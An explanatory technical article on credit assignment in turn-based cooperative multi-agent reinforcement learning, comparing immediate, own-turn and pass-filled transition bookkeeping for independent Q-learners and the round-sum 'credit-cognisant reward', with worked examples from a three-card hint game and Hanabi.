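# Credit assignment when cooperating agents take turns and see only part of the state

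## Agents that take turns, share a reward and see different things

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that scores its actions. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and share a single reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for that reward. It takes a particular form when the agents take turns and each sees only part of the situation, as players do in many card games and as language models do when each works on the output of the previous one.

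*Credit-cognisant reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperation* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2022) includes a two-player game that shows the credit assignment problem on a small scale. Each player holds three cards of rank 1, 2 or 3 and can see only the partner's cards. A target card lies face up between them. On each turn, a player either hints at one card in the partner's hand or plays a card from their own. The first card played ends the game, and the team scores 1 if it matches the target and 0 if it does not. In the best line of play, the first player points to the partner's matching card and the partner plays it. The team receives the point only when the partner plays, although without the hint the partner would have had to guess. Training the first player well therefore requires crediting the hint with some of that point.

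### The model and its notation

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a probability distribution over starting states, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, together with three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. The shared reward function assigns a number to each state and joint action. The observation function gives the probability of what the agents see after each step. The definition also includes a horizon, which is the number of steps before the process ends, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards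 count relative to earlier ones. Most work uses only one of these two.

"Decentralised" describes the agents' policies, the rules by which they choose actions. Each policy may depend only on that agent's own history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. The latest observation alone is often not enough, because two different states can look the same to an agent, which may then act identically in both even where the best actions differ (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*). According to Amato, policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

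Using the history takes a lot of computation, however. Suppose each agent has two actions and can receive two observations. In a three-step game, an agent can face 7 observation histories, which gives it 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies. A fourth step raises this to 15 histories and 32,768 policies, so two agents together have more than a billion joint policies. Finding the best joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so the worst-case running time is essentially doubly exponential, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees the whole state can be solved in polynomial time. In practice, researchers use learning methods that search for good policies but don't guarantee finding the best one.

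In Amato's definition, all the agents act at once at every step. Card games need a turn-based version. In the one Hu and Foerster (2019) use in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, only one agent chooses an action at each time step, while every other agent takes a "no-op", an action that does nothing. The other agents also see the last action, because a hint would be useless otherwise. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that every Dec-POMDP with simultaneous moves has a turn-based counterpart whose optimal solution is also optimal for the original.

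A time step in the turn-based model is one move, meaning one action by one agent. The P agents, numbered from 0 to P − 1, act in a fixed order, and P consecutive moves make up a round. Bredell and colleagues number the moves t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the rounds r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that agent i = t − rP acts at move t. A(t) stands for the action at that move and S(t, i) for what agent i observes; the capital S recalls the word "state", but it denotes one agent's partial view. The shared reward that the move produces is R(t+1), with the later index because it arrives together with the next situation. For three agents the first four moves look like this:

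| Move t | Round r | Acting agent i | Observation | Action | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | S(0, 0) | A(0) | R(1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | S(1, 1) | A(1) | R(2) |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | S(2, 2) | A(2) | R(3) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | S(3, 0) | A(3) | R(4) |

Agent 0 acts at move 0 and next at move 3. R(2) and R(3) arrive in between, on its teammates' moves. The formal model in *PettingZoo* (2020), a software library of multi-agent environments, allows every agent to receive a reward at every step, including steps on which it does not act, so the player who gave the hint can receive the reward for its partner's point. Whether a learning algorithm connects that reward with the hint depends on how it stores its experience.

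### How the agents learn

Most of the methods for this problem build on Q-learning. The quantity that an agent tries to maximise is the return: the rewards from a given move to the end of the game, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every move of delay, or R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) and so on. An action value Q(S, A) is an estimate of the return that follows action A in situation S if the agent plays its best from then on. After each move a single Q-learner corrects the estimate:

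Q(S(t), A(t)) ← Q(S(t), A(t)) + α [ R(t+1) + γ max Q(S(t+1), a) − Q(S(t), A(t)) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a available in the next situation, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The bootstrap target, R(t+1) + γ max Q(S(t+1), a), adds a reward the agent has already counted to its own estimate of the reward still to come.

That second part carries delayed rewards back to earlier actions. Suppose an action earns 0 but leads to a situation where the best action is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9. If α is 0.1 and the first action's value starts at 0, it rises to 0.09 after one update and 0.171 after two, and continues towards 0.9. Under partial observability, the agent's history replaces S. Deep Q-learning handles large problems by replacing the table of values with a neural network.

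The discount factor γ is the weight an agent gives to later rewards. Equivalently, 1 − γ is the probability that the game ends after any one step. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer explain both readings in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and insist that γ is part of the problem definition, not a setting for the experimenter to adjust. But Bredell and colleagues tuned γ separately for each method they compared, so their agents did not all optimise the same quantity.

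An agent that always took the action it currently values most would never find out whether another was better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one it values most.

The simplest way to train a team is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs this procedure on its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. If the teammates never changed, each agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem with a partial view. But they are learning too, so its environment keeps changing. The method can still perform well, though Amato reports that nobody yet knows which assumptions would guarantee convergence.

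Many teams also share parameters. All the agents use one value function or neural network, which is trained on all their experience, but each agent feeds in only its own observations. This speeds up learning because the shared function receives more updates. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) added an identifying number for each player to the input of one of their shared networks, so that the agents could still specialise to some degree.

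Sharing a network is a mild case of centralised training with decentralised execution. Centralised training lets agents exchange any information while they learn, including their observations and policies, but in execution each agent must act on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition and takes the term to cover any information or coordination that is available in training but not in execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where such information is easy to obtain.

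### Which move earned the reward, and which agent

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two problems. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining which past actions contributed to a reward. In a chess game won on move 40, a sacrifice on move 25 may have been decisive, and the moves in between may have added little. Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of determining whose actions contributed. In their example, robots can collect an item only if those standing next to it have enough combined skill. Three robots try to collect an item and all receive +1, although the left robot's skill was too low to help and the other two would have succeeded without it. A learner that receives only the shared reward will reinforce the left robot's useless action along with the others' useful ones. The two problems also compound, because the earlier moves that brought the left robot to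 the item deserve no credit either.

When agents act simultaneously, credit can be assigned in two stages. The 2024 paper *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes these as temporal credit assignment, which spreads a delayed reward over the time steps that led up to it, and agent credit assignment, which then works out what each agent contributed to each step's share. In a turn-based game, only one agent acts at each move, so deciding how much of a reward belongs to move t also decides how much belongs to the agent who made that move, and the second stage is unnecessary.

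When agents take turns, credit assignment becomes entirely a question of which earlier actions led to the reward, and that question is harder when the agents cooperate. A chess player who sacrifices a piece chooses the later replies to the opponent that lead to the win, but a player who gives a hint in a cooperative game relies on a teammate to turn it into a point. The teammate sees different information and follows a policy that is still changing, so the value of a hint depends on what the teammate has learned to do with it.

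The three-card game makes the dependence easy to calculate. When each hand holds exactly one matching card, a first player who plays a card blind scores 1/3 on average. If the partner acts on hints with probability q and otherwise plays a random card, a hint leads to a point one move later with probability 1/3 + 2q/3, so its discounted value is γ(1/3 + 2q/3). With γ = 0.9, hinting beats guessing once q exceeds about 6 per cent. With γ = 0.5, the partner must act on more than half of all hints for hinting to be better. If the partner never acts on them, guessing is better at any γ below 1. A first player who correctly learns this will stop hinting, so the partner gets no chance to learn to use hints. Bard and colleagues describe the general case, an equilibrium in which players neither send information nor attend to it, and no player gains by starting to communicate because the others would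 ignore it.

The same structure occurs outside games. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams, including teams of language models, that act in a fixed order for one shared reward. When the team reward is a sum of one contribution per agent, an agent's credit can be split into a direct effect, from its own contribution, and an indirect effect, from how its action changes what later agents do. The indirect effect disappears if later agents ignore what earlier ones did. A hint in the three-card game has no direct effect, so a method that measures only direct effects would give it no credit, however well the partner used it.

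### Hanabi

Most tests of turn-based credit assignment use Hanabi or a reduced version of it. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players that Bard and colleagues proposed as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four in larger games, and sees everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

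On a turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens, and with no tokens left nobody can hint.
- Discard a card. The player draws a replacement and the team recovers a token. This is possible only when the team has fewer than eight.
- Play a card. If it is the next in its colour's sequence it goes on the stack, and finishing a stack also recovers a token. If it is not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. In either case the player draws a new card.

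The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one final turn after a player draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0, so one late mistake can erase all the points earned earlier. Much of the research before 2019 instead counted the cards the team had played before it failed, and scores under the two rules are not directly comparable.

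Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. For example, if a partner points out a single red card when other hints were available, the partner probably means that the card is playable now. Such inferences work only if the hinter and the receiver use the same convention, so players depend on their partner's policy much more than in the three-card game.

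The delays are longer too. In a five-player game, a hint to the player who sits just before the hinter cannot produce a point until four moves later. A hint that protects a 5 may take much longer to produce a point, because players often hold 5s for many turns before they can play them. Some losses show up only as missing later rewards. Once the team has discarded both green 2s, for example, it can no longer earn the four points for the green 2, 3, 4 and 5.

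## Independent Q-learning when others move between an agent's turns

A Q-learner stores its experience as transitions, each made up of an observation, the action the agent took, a reward and a next observation. It computes the bootstrap target from the last two. Their meaning is clear when the agent is alone in its environment, but when P agents take turns, P − 1 teammates move before the agent acts again, and both become ambiguous. The usual notation doesn't resolve this ambiguity. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), for example, describes independent single-agent learners as a straightforward strategy for multi-agent problems and gives the standard target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ could be what the agent sees right after its own move or what it sees a round later.

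Researchers have used both readings and a third method, in which the agent records a "pass" for every move another agent makes. Whether a hint can receive any credit depends on the method.

### Stopping right after the agent's own move

Bredell and colleagues write the turn-based version of independent Q-learning with immediate transitions. The agent i that acts at move t stores

⟨ S(t, i), A(t), R(t+1), S(t+1, i) ⟩

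and makes the update

Q(S(t, i), A(t)) ← Q(S(t, i), A(t)) + α [ R(t+1) + γ max Q(S(t+1, i), a) − Q(S(t, i), A(t)) ]

Here S(t+1, i) is what agent i sees right after its own move, when it is the next agent's turn. With three agents, agent 0 stores S(0, 0), A(0), R(1) and S(1, 0) for its first move, and S(3, 0), A(3), R(4) and S(4, 0) for its second. None of its transitions include R(2) or R(3). Agent 1 stores R(2) with A(1), and agent 2 stores R(3) with A(2).

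This formula takes a maximum over moves at S(t+1, i), where agent i cannot act. It looks like the single-agent formula with an index added, but in the single-agent case the agent acts at the next observation, so its next update improves the estimate that the target used.

In the three-card hint game, player 0 hints at the partner's matching card. Nobody has played a card yet, so R(1) = 0, and the stored transition ends in S(1, 0), player 0's view of the table while the partner is deciding. The partner then plays the card, the team receives R(2) = 1 and the game ends. Player 0 never acts again, so it stores no more transitions. The target for the hint is 0 + γ max Q(S(1, 0), a), so the hint's value depends entirely on the Q-table's entries for S(1, 0).

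What the next observation contains depends on how observations are encoded. The analysis below is derived from the update rule and is not a finding of Bredell and colleagues. They attribute the weakness of independent Q-learners to rewards that arrive on teammates' turns, and mention the next observation only briefly, as a cause of abrupt shifts in an agent's perspective.

Suppose first that observations mark whose turn it is, so S(1, 0) is marked "partner to move". An agent updates values only for observations at which it acted, and none of those has that mark, so the values at S(1, 0) never change from their initial values, which are 0 in the algorithm of Bredell and colleagues. The hint's target is then 0 in every game, whether or not the partner scores, and the hint's value stays at 0. The value of a blind play settles around 1/3, so the agent learns to guess. Sharing one table between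 the players doesn't help, because the partner also updates only on its own turns. If every value started at 1 instead, the hint's value would settle at 0.9 (with γ = 0.9), and the agent would prefer hinting because of the initial values, whatever the partner did.

In longer games, the same argument applies to every move. If all values start at 0 and the agent never updates the values of off-turn observations, each action value converges to the expected reward for that move alone, so the agent behaves as if γ were 0. In Hanabi, it would learn some value for playing cards and none for hinting.

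Now suppose that observations do not mark the turn and contain only the partner's cards, the target and the hints the agent has received. Giving a hint changes none of these, so S(1, 0) is identical to S(0, 0), and the update computes the hint's value as though the hinter could move again at once. The hinter's best move would then be to guess, which is worth 1/3, so the hint's value settles at 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, just below the value of guessing immediately. This value is the same whether the hint points to the right card or the wrong one, even if the partner ignores hints. The correct value of a hint at the matching card is 0.9 when the partner always acts on hints.

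In a longer game, an unmarked observation can give a hint a fairly high value for the wrong reason. A Hanabi player who hints now may play a card of its own a few turns later. If its view right after the hint resembles its view on a later turn, the hint's target includes the points the player expects to score itself but still omits the partner's point.

The two encodings differ less when a neural network estimates the values. A network gives estimates even for inputs it was never trained on, and a turn marker is only one of many input features. The network's estimates for off-turn observations will therefore tend to resemble those for similar on-turn observations, but no update ever corrects them.

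It is unclear which case applies to the experiments. Bredell and colleagues describe the input to their networks as a one-hot encoded tuple, a list of zeros and ones in which each 1 marks the category that applies, but they do not say whether it records the turn. They give no encoding for the three-card game. Their independent learners eventually reached a perfect score in that game, though slowly and with more moves than necessary. They could not have done so if the value of a hint had stayed at 0 or 0.3. Their observations may have overlapped in some other way. For instance, if the table recorded the latest hint and the card's rank but not who received the hint, the hinter's view after a good hint would look like the view of a player who has just learned which card to play. That player's action has a high value, so the hint would get a high value too.

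### Counting only the points scored on one's own turns

Replacing S(t+1, i) with S(t+P, i), the agent's observation on its next turn, cures the problem of untrained values, but a second fault remains if the agent still counts only R(t+1). Its action values then estimate

R(t+1) + γR(t+1+P) + γ²R(t+1+2P) + …

while the team's return is

R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

In the three-card game, the hint is still worth 0, because the partner's point is not a term in the first sum.

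The two sums can also rank actions differently when the agent has points of its own to score. For example, in a two-player Hanabi game, the green 1 is on the stack and player 0 knows it holds a playable red 1. The partner holds the green 2, 3, 4 and 5, and is about to discard the 2, which is the last copy left. Player 0 can play its red 1 now, or hint to save the green 2 and play the red 1 on its next turn. With γ = 0.9, its own points are worth 1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so it plays the red 1 and the team loses four points. Without discounting, the P individual sums add up to the team's return, so each agent maximises its own share of the total and may reduce the others' shares.

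In the standard version of independent learning that Amato presents, each agent receives the joint reward at every step. The fault appears when someone adapts the algorithm to turn-taking and assigns each reward only to the agent that has just moved.

### Waiting for the agent's next turn

An own-turn transition corrects both faults:

⟨ S(t, i), A(t), C(t+1), S(t+P, i) ⟩

Here C(t+1) is the sum of the shared rewards from move t until agent i's next turn, and the update becomes

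Q(S(t, i), A(t)) ← Q(S(t, i), A(t)) + α [ C(t+1) + γ max Q(S(t+P, i), a) − Q(S(t, i), A(t)) ]

Agent i now treats its teammates' moves as part of the environment's response to its action. In the three-card game, the hint's transition includes the reward R(1) + R(2) = 1 and ends when the game does, so there is no later value to bootstrap from and the target is 1. With α = 0.1, the hint's value rises from 0 to 0.1 the first time the partner plays the right card.

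In 2022, Bredell and colleagues modified independent Q-learning to credit each action with all the rewards the agent receives before its next turn, but the convention was older. Terry, Grammel and colleagues had defined an action's reward this way in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020), which sets out the formal model behind the PettingZoo library. In their account, the reward is not fully defined until that next turn. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), which trains policies directly instead of deriving them from action values, gave each Hanabi player the rewards from its own move and from all the others' moves up to its next turn. In OpenSpiel, a library of games for reinforcement learning, the function that returns rewards gives each player what it has received since it last acted. Learning only from the immediate transition is therefore a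 weak way to adapt independent Q-learning, and beating it is a low bar for a new method.

With own-turn transitions, an agent has to keep each move in a temporary buffer until its next turn, which delays the update by P moves. The delay affects only training, since the agents choose their actions in the same way as before. Some agents will not have another turn before the game ends, so Bredell and colleagues add a final loop that gives each of these agents the rewards that followed its last move and uses the end of the game as the next observation. Without that loop, the hint in the three-card game would never produce an update.

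Programmers run into this in practice. *How to distribute the final reward among agents*, a post by deepgravity on the forum for the reinforcement learning library RLlib, described a two-agent game in which the second agent's move triggers the team's final reward. The environment could easily give that reward to the second agent, but the first agent had already received its reward for the previous step. The proposed workaround was to run the finished game for one more step, force the first agent to do nothing, and give it the final reward then.

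Adding up all the rewards that arrive before an agent's next turn includes some that have little to do with its action. Terry and colleagues found this in Pursuit, a simulation in which eight agents try to surround 30 randomly moving evaders. The evaders moved after the pursuers but before the program checked for captures, so a pursuer's reward depended partly on luck. When the researchers removed that random part, a deep Q-learning method collected 22 per cent more reward on average over four training runs. Some of the gain may reflect easier captures, since evaders could no longer escape before the check. This fix is suitable only when the later moves don't respond to the agent's action. In the three-card game, dropping the reward from the partner's move would remove the only evidence that the hint worked.

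### Recording a pass at every move

Agents can also record experience by literally following the turn-based model in which waiting agents take a no-op. Each agent stores an entry for every move, including the shared reward, and records its own action as "pass" when a teammate acted. Hu and Foerster trained their independent Hanabi learners this way. The learners used recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one observation to the next, so each player had to process every observation to keep its memory up to date. While waiting, it could choose only "pass". At the end of a game, each player added its own version of the whole episode to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the learner samples from during training.

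In the three-card game, player 0 now stores two entries. The first is for the hint, which still has reward 0 and bootstraps from S(1, 0). The second records that player 0 passed at S(1, 0) and the team received 1. The value of passing there rises towards 1, so the hint's value rises towards γ × 1 = 0.9. An observation that marks whose turn it is causes no problem here, because every off-turn observation has its own entry for training.

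Since "pass" is the only legal action at a waiting observation, the maximum there has a single term. With three agents, substituting one target into the next gives

R(1) + γR(2) + γ²R(3) + γ³ max Q(S(3, 0), a)

This is the target of an own-turn transition in which each reward is discounted by the number of moves it took to arrive. If the teammates' policies stayed fixed, both methods would therefore lead to the same values. Bredell and colleagues instead leave the rewards within a round undiscounted and apply γ once per round, so the same γ discounts future rewards differently in the two systems. Hu and Foerster discounted at every move with γ = 0.999, which reduces the value of a reward by less than half a per cent over four moves.

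The two methods differ more in how quickly the reward reaches the hint. Suppose that every value starts at 0, that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that the partner always turns the hint into a point, and that the learner updates once per move in order of play. Under pass-filled bookkeeping, the hint's value is still 0 after the first game and 0.009 after the second. It exceeds 1/3, the value of a blind guess, after 13 successful hints, compared with five for an own-turn transition with the same discounting. In a five-player game, learning can take longer, because a point scored four moves after the hint must first raise the values of four successive passes. Hu and Foerster reduced this delay with n-step returns, which add several rewards before bootstrapping.

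The records are also much larger. Hu and Foerster capped a game at 80 moves, so a full-length game with five players produces five sequences of 80 entries, and only about 16 entries in each sequence contain a real decision. Their independent learners still averaged more than 20 of Hanabi's 25 points with every number of players from two to five.

For agent 0's first move in a three-agent game, the options compare as follows:

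| Bookkeeping | What agent 0 stores | When it can update | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate transition | S(0, 0), A(0), R(1), S(1, 0) | Right after move 0 | R(2) and R(3), and a trained value for the next observation |
| Own-turn transition | S(0, 0), A(0), R(1) + R(2) + R(3), S(3, 0) | When its next turn comes, or when the game ends | Its observations after moves 0 and 1, and the record of which move earned which reward |
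| Pass-filled transitions | S(0, 0), A(0), R(1), S(1, 0); then S(1, 0), pass, R(2), S(2, 0); then S(2, 0), pass, R(3), S(3, 0) | After every move | No rewards or observations, but it needs three times as many entries and more updates to carry a reward back |

An agent that stores transitions from one of its turns to the next still knows what its teammates did in between if its next observation includes their latest moves. Without those moves, the agent may be unable to tell why a card has disappeared from a teammate's hand.

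*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* compares keeping an agent's inactive steps with dropping them in a related setting, StarCraft combat tasks where an agent can die while its teammates fight on and the team keeps earning rewards. Keeping the steps after death worked best, provided that for those steps the value network received a blank input with the agent's identifying number instead of the usual description of the battle. Dropping them and adding the later rewards to the agent's last live step did clearly worse, which the paper attributes to the noisier estimate produced when a single entry contains every remaining reward. Keeping the steps without blanking the input also did worse, probably because dead agents accounted for only about 20 per cent of the data, so the network had few chances to learn what such inputs were worth.

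The result only partly applies to turn-taking. A dead agent never acts again, so its last entry may have to include the rewards from a long stretch of play, while a Hanabi player waits for at most four moves. Waiting is also common in Hanabi, taking up half of each player's steps with two players and four fifths with five. For Hanabi, the same researchers dropped the waiting steps and added up the rewards.

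## Adding up the shared reward across a round

An own-turn transition stores the round sum as its reward. For the agent that acts at move t, this sum is

C(t+1) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(t+P)

Bredell and colleagues call C(t+1) the credit-cognisant reward, or CCR. They think of it as action and reaction. The team gains R(t+1) from the move itself and the other P − 1 terms while the teammates reply.

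The sum has to stop where the bootstrap begins. With three agents, the value of agent 0's view at move 3 already estimates R(4) and all later rewards. Adding up R(1) to R(4) and bootstrapping from move 3 therefore counts R(4) twice, while adding only R(1) and R(2) leaves out R(3).

### The algorithm

During round 0 the program only fills the temporary buffer, because nobody has had a second turn yet. From round 1 on, each time agent i acts at move t, the algorithm does the following:

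1. It looks back P moves, to τ = t − P, when the same agent last acted.
2. It adds the rewards R(τ+1) to R(τ+P) from the buffer to get C(τ+1).
3. It moves Q(S(τ, i), A(τ)) towards C(τ+1) + γ max Q(S(t, i), a).

When the game ends, the final loop updates the last P moves in order, and each sum stops with the last reward of the game. In a three-agent game that ends after five moves, the updates are:

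| Move | Agent | Rewards in the sum | Bootstraps from | When the update runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | R(1) + R(2) + R(3) | S(3, 0) | At move 3 |
| 1 | 1 | R(2) + R(3) + R(4) | S(4, 1) | At move 4 |
| 2 | 2 | R(3) + R(4) + R(5) | Nothing | After the game |
| 3 | 0 | R(4) + R(5) | Nothing | After the game |
| 4 | 1 | R(5) | Nothing | After the game |

An implementation of the published pseudocode has to fill in some details. The pseudocode checks whether the game is over only once per round, but a card game can end on any move. The final loop also has to continue from agent 2 to agents 0 and 1, as in the table. Finally, the pseudocode adds γ max Q for the final observation. This is harmless if the Q-values are in a lookup table that starts at 0 and no final observation looks like one from the middle of a game. A neural network may output a nonzero value there, so the program has to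 set that term to 0.

With deep Q-learning, only the contents of the replay buffer change. The program stores each transition once its round sum is complete, and the network and loss function keep their form. The method adds no settings to tune. Bredell and colleagues note that the agents must share their rewards during training, which is not always feasible. Agents in a Dec-POMDP already receive the same reward, so this requirement matters only in systems that send each reward to the agent that just moved.

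### The teammates as part of the environment

The update treats the teammates' moves as part of the environment, as *PettingZoo* also does. The following derivation justifies this.

Suppose that the teammates' policies are fixed, and that agent i acts at move t with history h. The team's return from that move, G(t), splits at the agent's next turn:

G(t) = [ R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γ^(P−1) R(t+P) ] + γ^P G(t+P)

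This only groups the terms. Next, average over everything that agent i does not control between its two turns, namely the hidden cards, the cards drawn and the teammates' choices. If the agent plays its best from its next turn on, the value of action a is

Q(h, a) = E[ R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γ^(P−1) R(t+P) + γ^P max Q(h′, a′) ]

where h′ is the agent's history at move t+P. The equation has the same form as the one for a single agent: a reward, a next situation and an estimate of what follows. The teammates' policies affect only the probabilities, as dice would.

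A semi-Markov decision process is a decision problem in which an action can last more than one time step. It is the usual way to analyse options, which Bredell (2024) describes as actions that extend over several time steps. A hint in Hanabi takes only one move, but the player who gives it cannot choose again for P moves, so mathematically it resembles an action that lasts a whole round.

The argument assumes that the teammates' policies stay fixed and that the value depends on the agent's full history. Neither condition holds in most training, so the equation describes the update's target, which the learner may not reach.

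### Discounting by the move or by the round

The equation above discounts per move, whereas the credit-cognisant reward discounts per round. The two agree only when γ = 1. Most formal accounts of Hanabi discount per move. For example, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) defines the return as a discounted sum of the common reward over all time steps, regardless of which agent acted.

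To convert one discount factor into the other, raise the per-move factor to the power P. With two players, 0.5 per round is therefore √0.5, or about 0.71, per move. With five players it is about 0.87 per move, so the same setting makes agents in larger games care more about distant moves. The conversion is exact only for rewards that arrive a whole number of rounds later. With two players, the weights are:

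| Delay in moves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per round | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.71 per move | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

For hints, the second column matters most, because it shows a delay of one move. When γ applies by the round, a point that the partner scores right after a hint counts in full. In the three-card game, where the partner acts on hints with probability q, a hint at the matching card is then worth 1/3 + 2q/3 whatever γ is, so hinting beats a blind guess if the partner ever acts on hints. With a discount of 0.71 per move, hinting is better only if the partner acts on more than 21 per cent of hints. Leaving out the discount within the round therefore helps a pair of agents start a convention, and this effect is separate from that of including the partner's point in the sum.

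It also means the agents no longer pursue exactly the same goal. Each agent's window starts at its own move, so two rewards can fall in the same window for one agent and in different windows for another. Suppose three agents discount by 0.5 per round and can steer the team towards either a certain point at R(4) or a 60 per cent chance of a point at R(3). For agent 0 at move 0, R(3) is in the current window and R(4) is in the next, so the gamble is worth 0.6 and the certain point 0.5, and it prefers the gamble. For agent 1 at move 1, both rewards are in the current window, so the gamble is worth 0.6 and the certain point 1, and it prefers the certain point. Under per-move discounting, R(4) always weighs γ times as much as R(3), so the agents agree. With per-round discounting at γ = 0.9, they also agree in this example, so the problem arises mainly at low discount factors.

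*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* uses both conventions. For Hanabi, it adds up the rewards without discounting. When it drops a StarCraft agent's steps after death, it discounts the sum at every step. The choice hardly matters in Hanabi, because with the paper's γ of 0.99, discounting would reduce the value of a teammate's point by at most 4 per cent.

### Each reward counts once for each agent

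Overlapping sums look as if they might count the same reward several times. They don't, as far as any single agent is concerned, because its windows fit together without gaps or overlaps. Take three agents and six moves, with rewards R(1) to R(6). Agent 0 acts at moves 0 and 3. It collects R(1) to R(3) for its first action and R(4) to R(6) for its second, so its total is the team's total. The full picture is:

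| Reward | Agent 0 adds it to | Agent 1 adds it to | Agent 2 adds it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(1) | Move 0 | – | – |
| R(2) | Move 0 | Move 1 | – |
| R(3) | Move 0 | Move 1 | Move 2 |
| R(4) | Move 3 | Move 1 | Move 2 |
| R(5) | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 2 |
| R(6) | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 |

Agent 1 misses R(1), and agent 2 misses R(1) and R(2), but each misses only rewards that arrived before it first acted. Each agent therefore receives every reward the team earns from its own first move onwards. Without discounting, an agent that maximises its own total also maximises the team's.

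R(3) counts three times across the three agents. This is correct because each action value estimates what the whole team will earn from that decision on, so the same reward can belong in all three estimates. Counting it three times would be a mistake if action values were meant to divide the reward among the agents.

### When the order of play changes

Adding exactly P rewards works only if every agent acts once per round. *PettingZoo* mentions the reverse card in Uno, which changes the direction of play. Uno is competitive, but a cooperative game could have the same card. Suppose four players start in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, and player 1 reverses the direction at move 1. Player 0 then acts at moves 0, 2 and 6, and players 3, 2 and 1 act at moves 3, 4 and 5. Player 0 should collect R(1) and R(2) for its first action and R(3) to R(6) for its second. A program that always added four rewards would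 give the first action R(1) to R(4), count R(3) and R(4) again for the second action, and bootstrap the first action's return from move 4, when it is player 2's turn.

The general rule is to keep adding rewards until the agent's next decision, however many moves that takes. The easiest way is to keep a running total for each agent. The program adds every reward to all the totals, and when an agent's turn comes, it credits that agent's total to its previous action and resets the total to 0.

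By the same rule, if D moves pass before the agent's next decision, the later value should be multiplied by γ^D, where γ is the discount per move. If γ is instead applied once per turn, a reward's weight depends on how many turns the agent has had. In the reversed game, player 0 has decided twice more, at moves 2 and 6, by the time R(7) arrives, so R(7) has weight γ². Without the reversal, it would have decided only once more, at move 4, and R(7) would have weight γ. At γ = 0.5, the same point on the same move is worth half as much because the agent had an extra turn. This gives the agent a reason to prefer actions that postpone its next turn.

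### Earlier uses of the round sum

Software libraries such as PettingZoo compute this sum automatically. According to *Basic Usage*, a page of PettingZoo's documentation, the function that a program calls at the start of an agent's turn returns the agent's cumulative reward since it last acted. The reward from the latest single move is available separately. When an agent has finished, it gets one more turn, on which the program can read its final reward but must submit an empty action. The library then removes the agent. This extra turn does the same job as Bredell and colleagues' final loop.

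In RLlib, an agent's observations mark where each sum of rewards starts and ends. A thread on the library's forum, *Training for turn-based sequential games*, concerns a bargaining game in which one agent proposes how to split a dollar and the other accepts or refuses. The user planned to give the proposer a dummy reward of 0 until the reply was in, and hoped the network would learn to ignore it. Another user explained that this 0 is a real reward. If an agent acts at step t and next at step t+5, RLlib adds up the rewards it receives in between and credits them to the action at step t. Steps at which the agent has no observation do not appear in its training data. RLlib records the time of each entry, so a program could recover D, but most algorithms don't use it.

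*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* describes the round sum for Hanabi in an appendix that was in the first version, posted on 2 March 2021. In its four-player example, the window slides forward one move at a time, as in the formula for C(t+1). Bredell and colleagues submitted their paper later, on 22 October 2022.

There may be an even earlier case. According to its release note, *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the Hanabi Learning Environment, the software released with the benchmark in 2019, included a learning agent built on Dopamine, a framework for reinforcement learning research. Bard and colleagues tested an agent of this kind called Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. It mostly gave hints about rank, typically to show that the partner's newest card was playable, so its hints must have received some credit for the partner's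 points. That credit could have come from summing the reward across a round or from another method, and the agent's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

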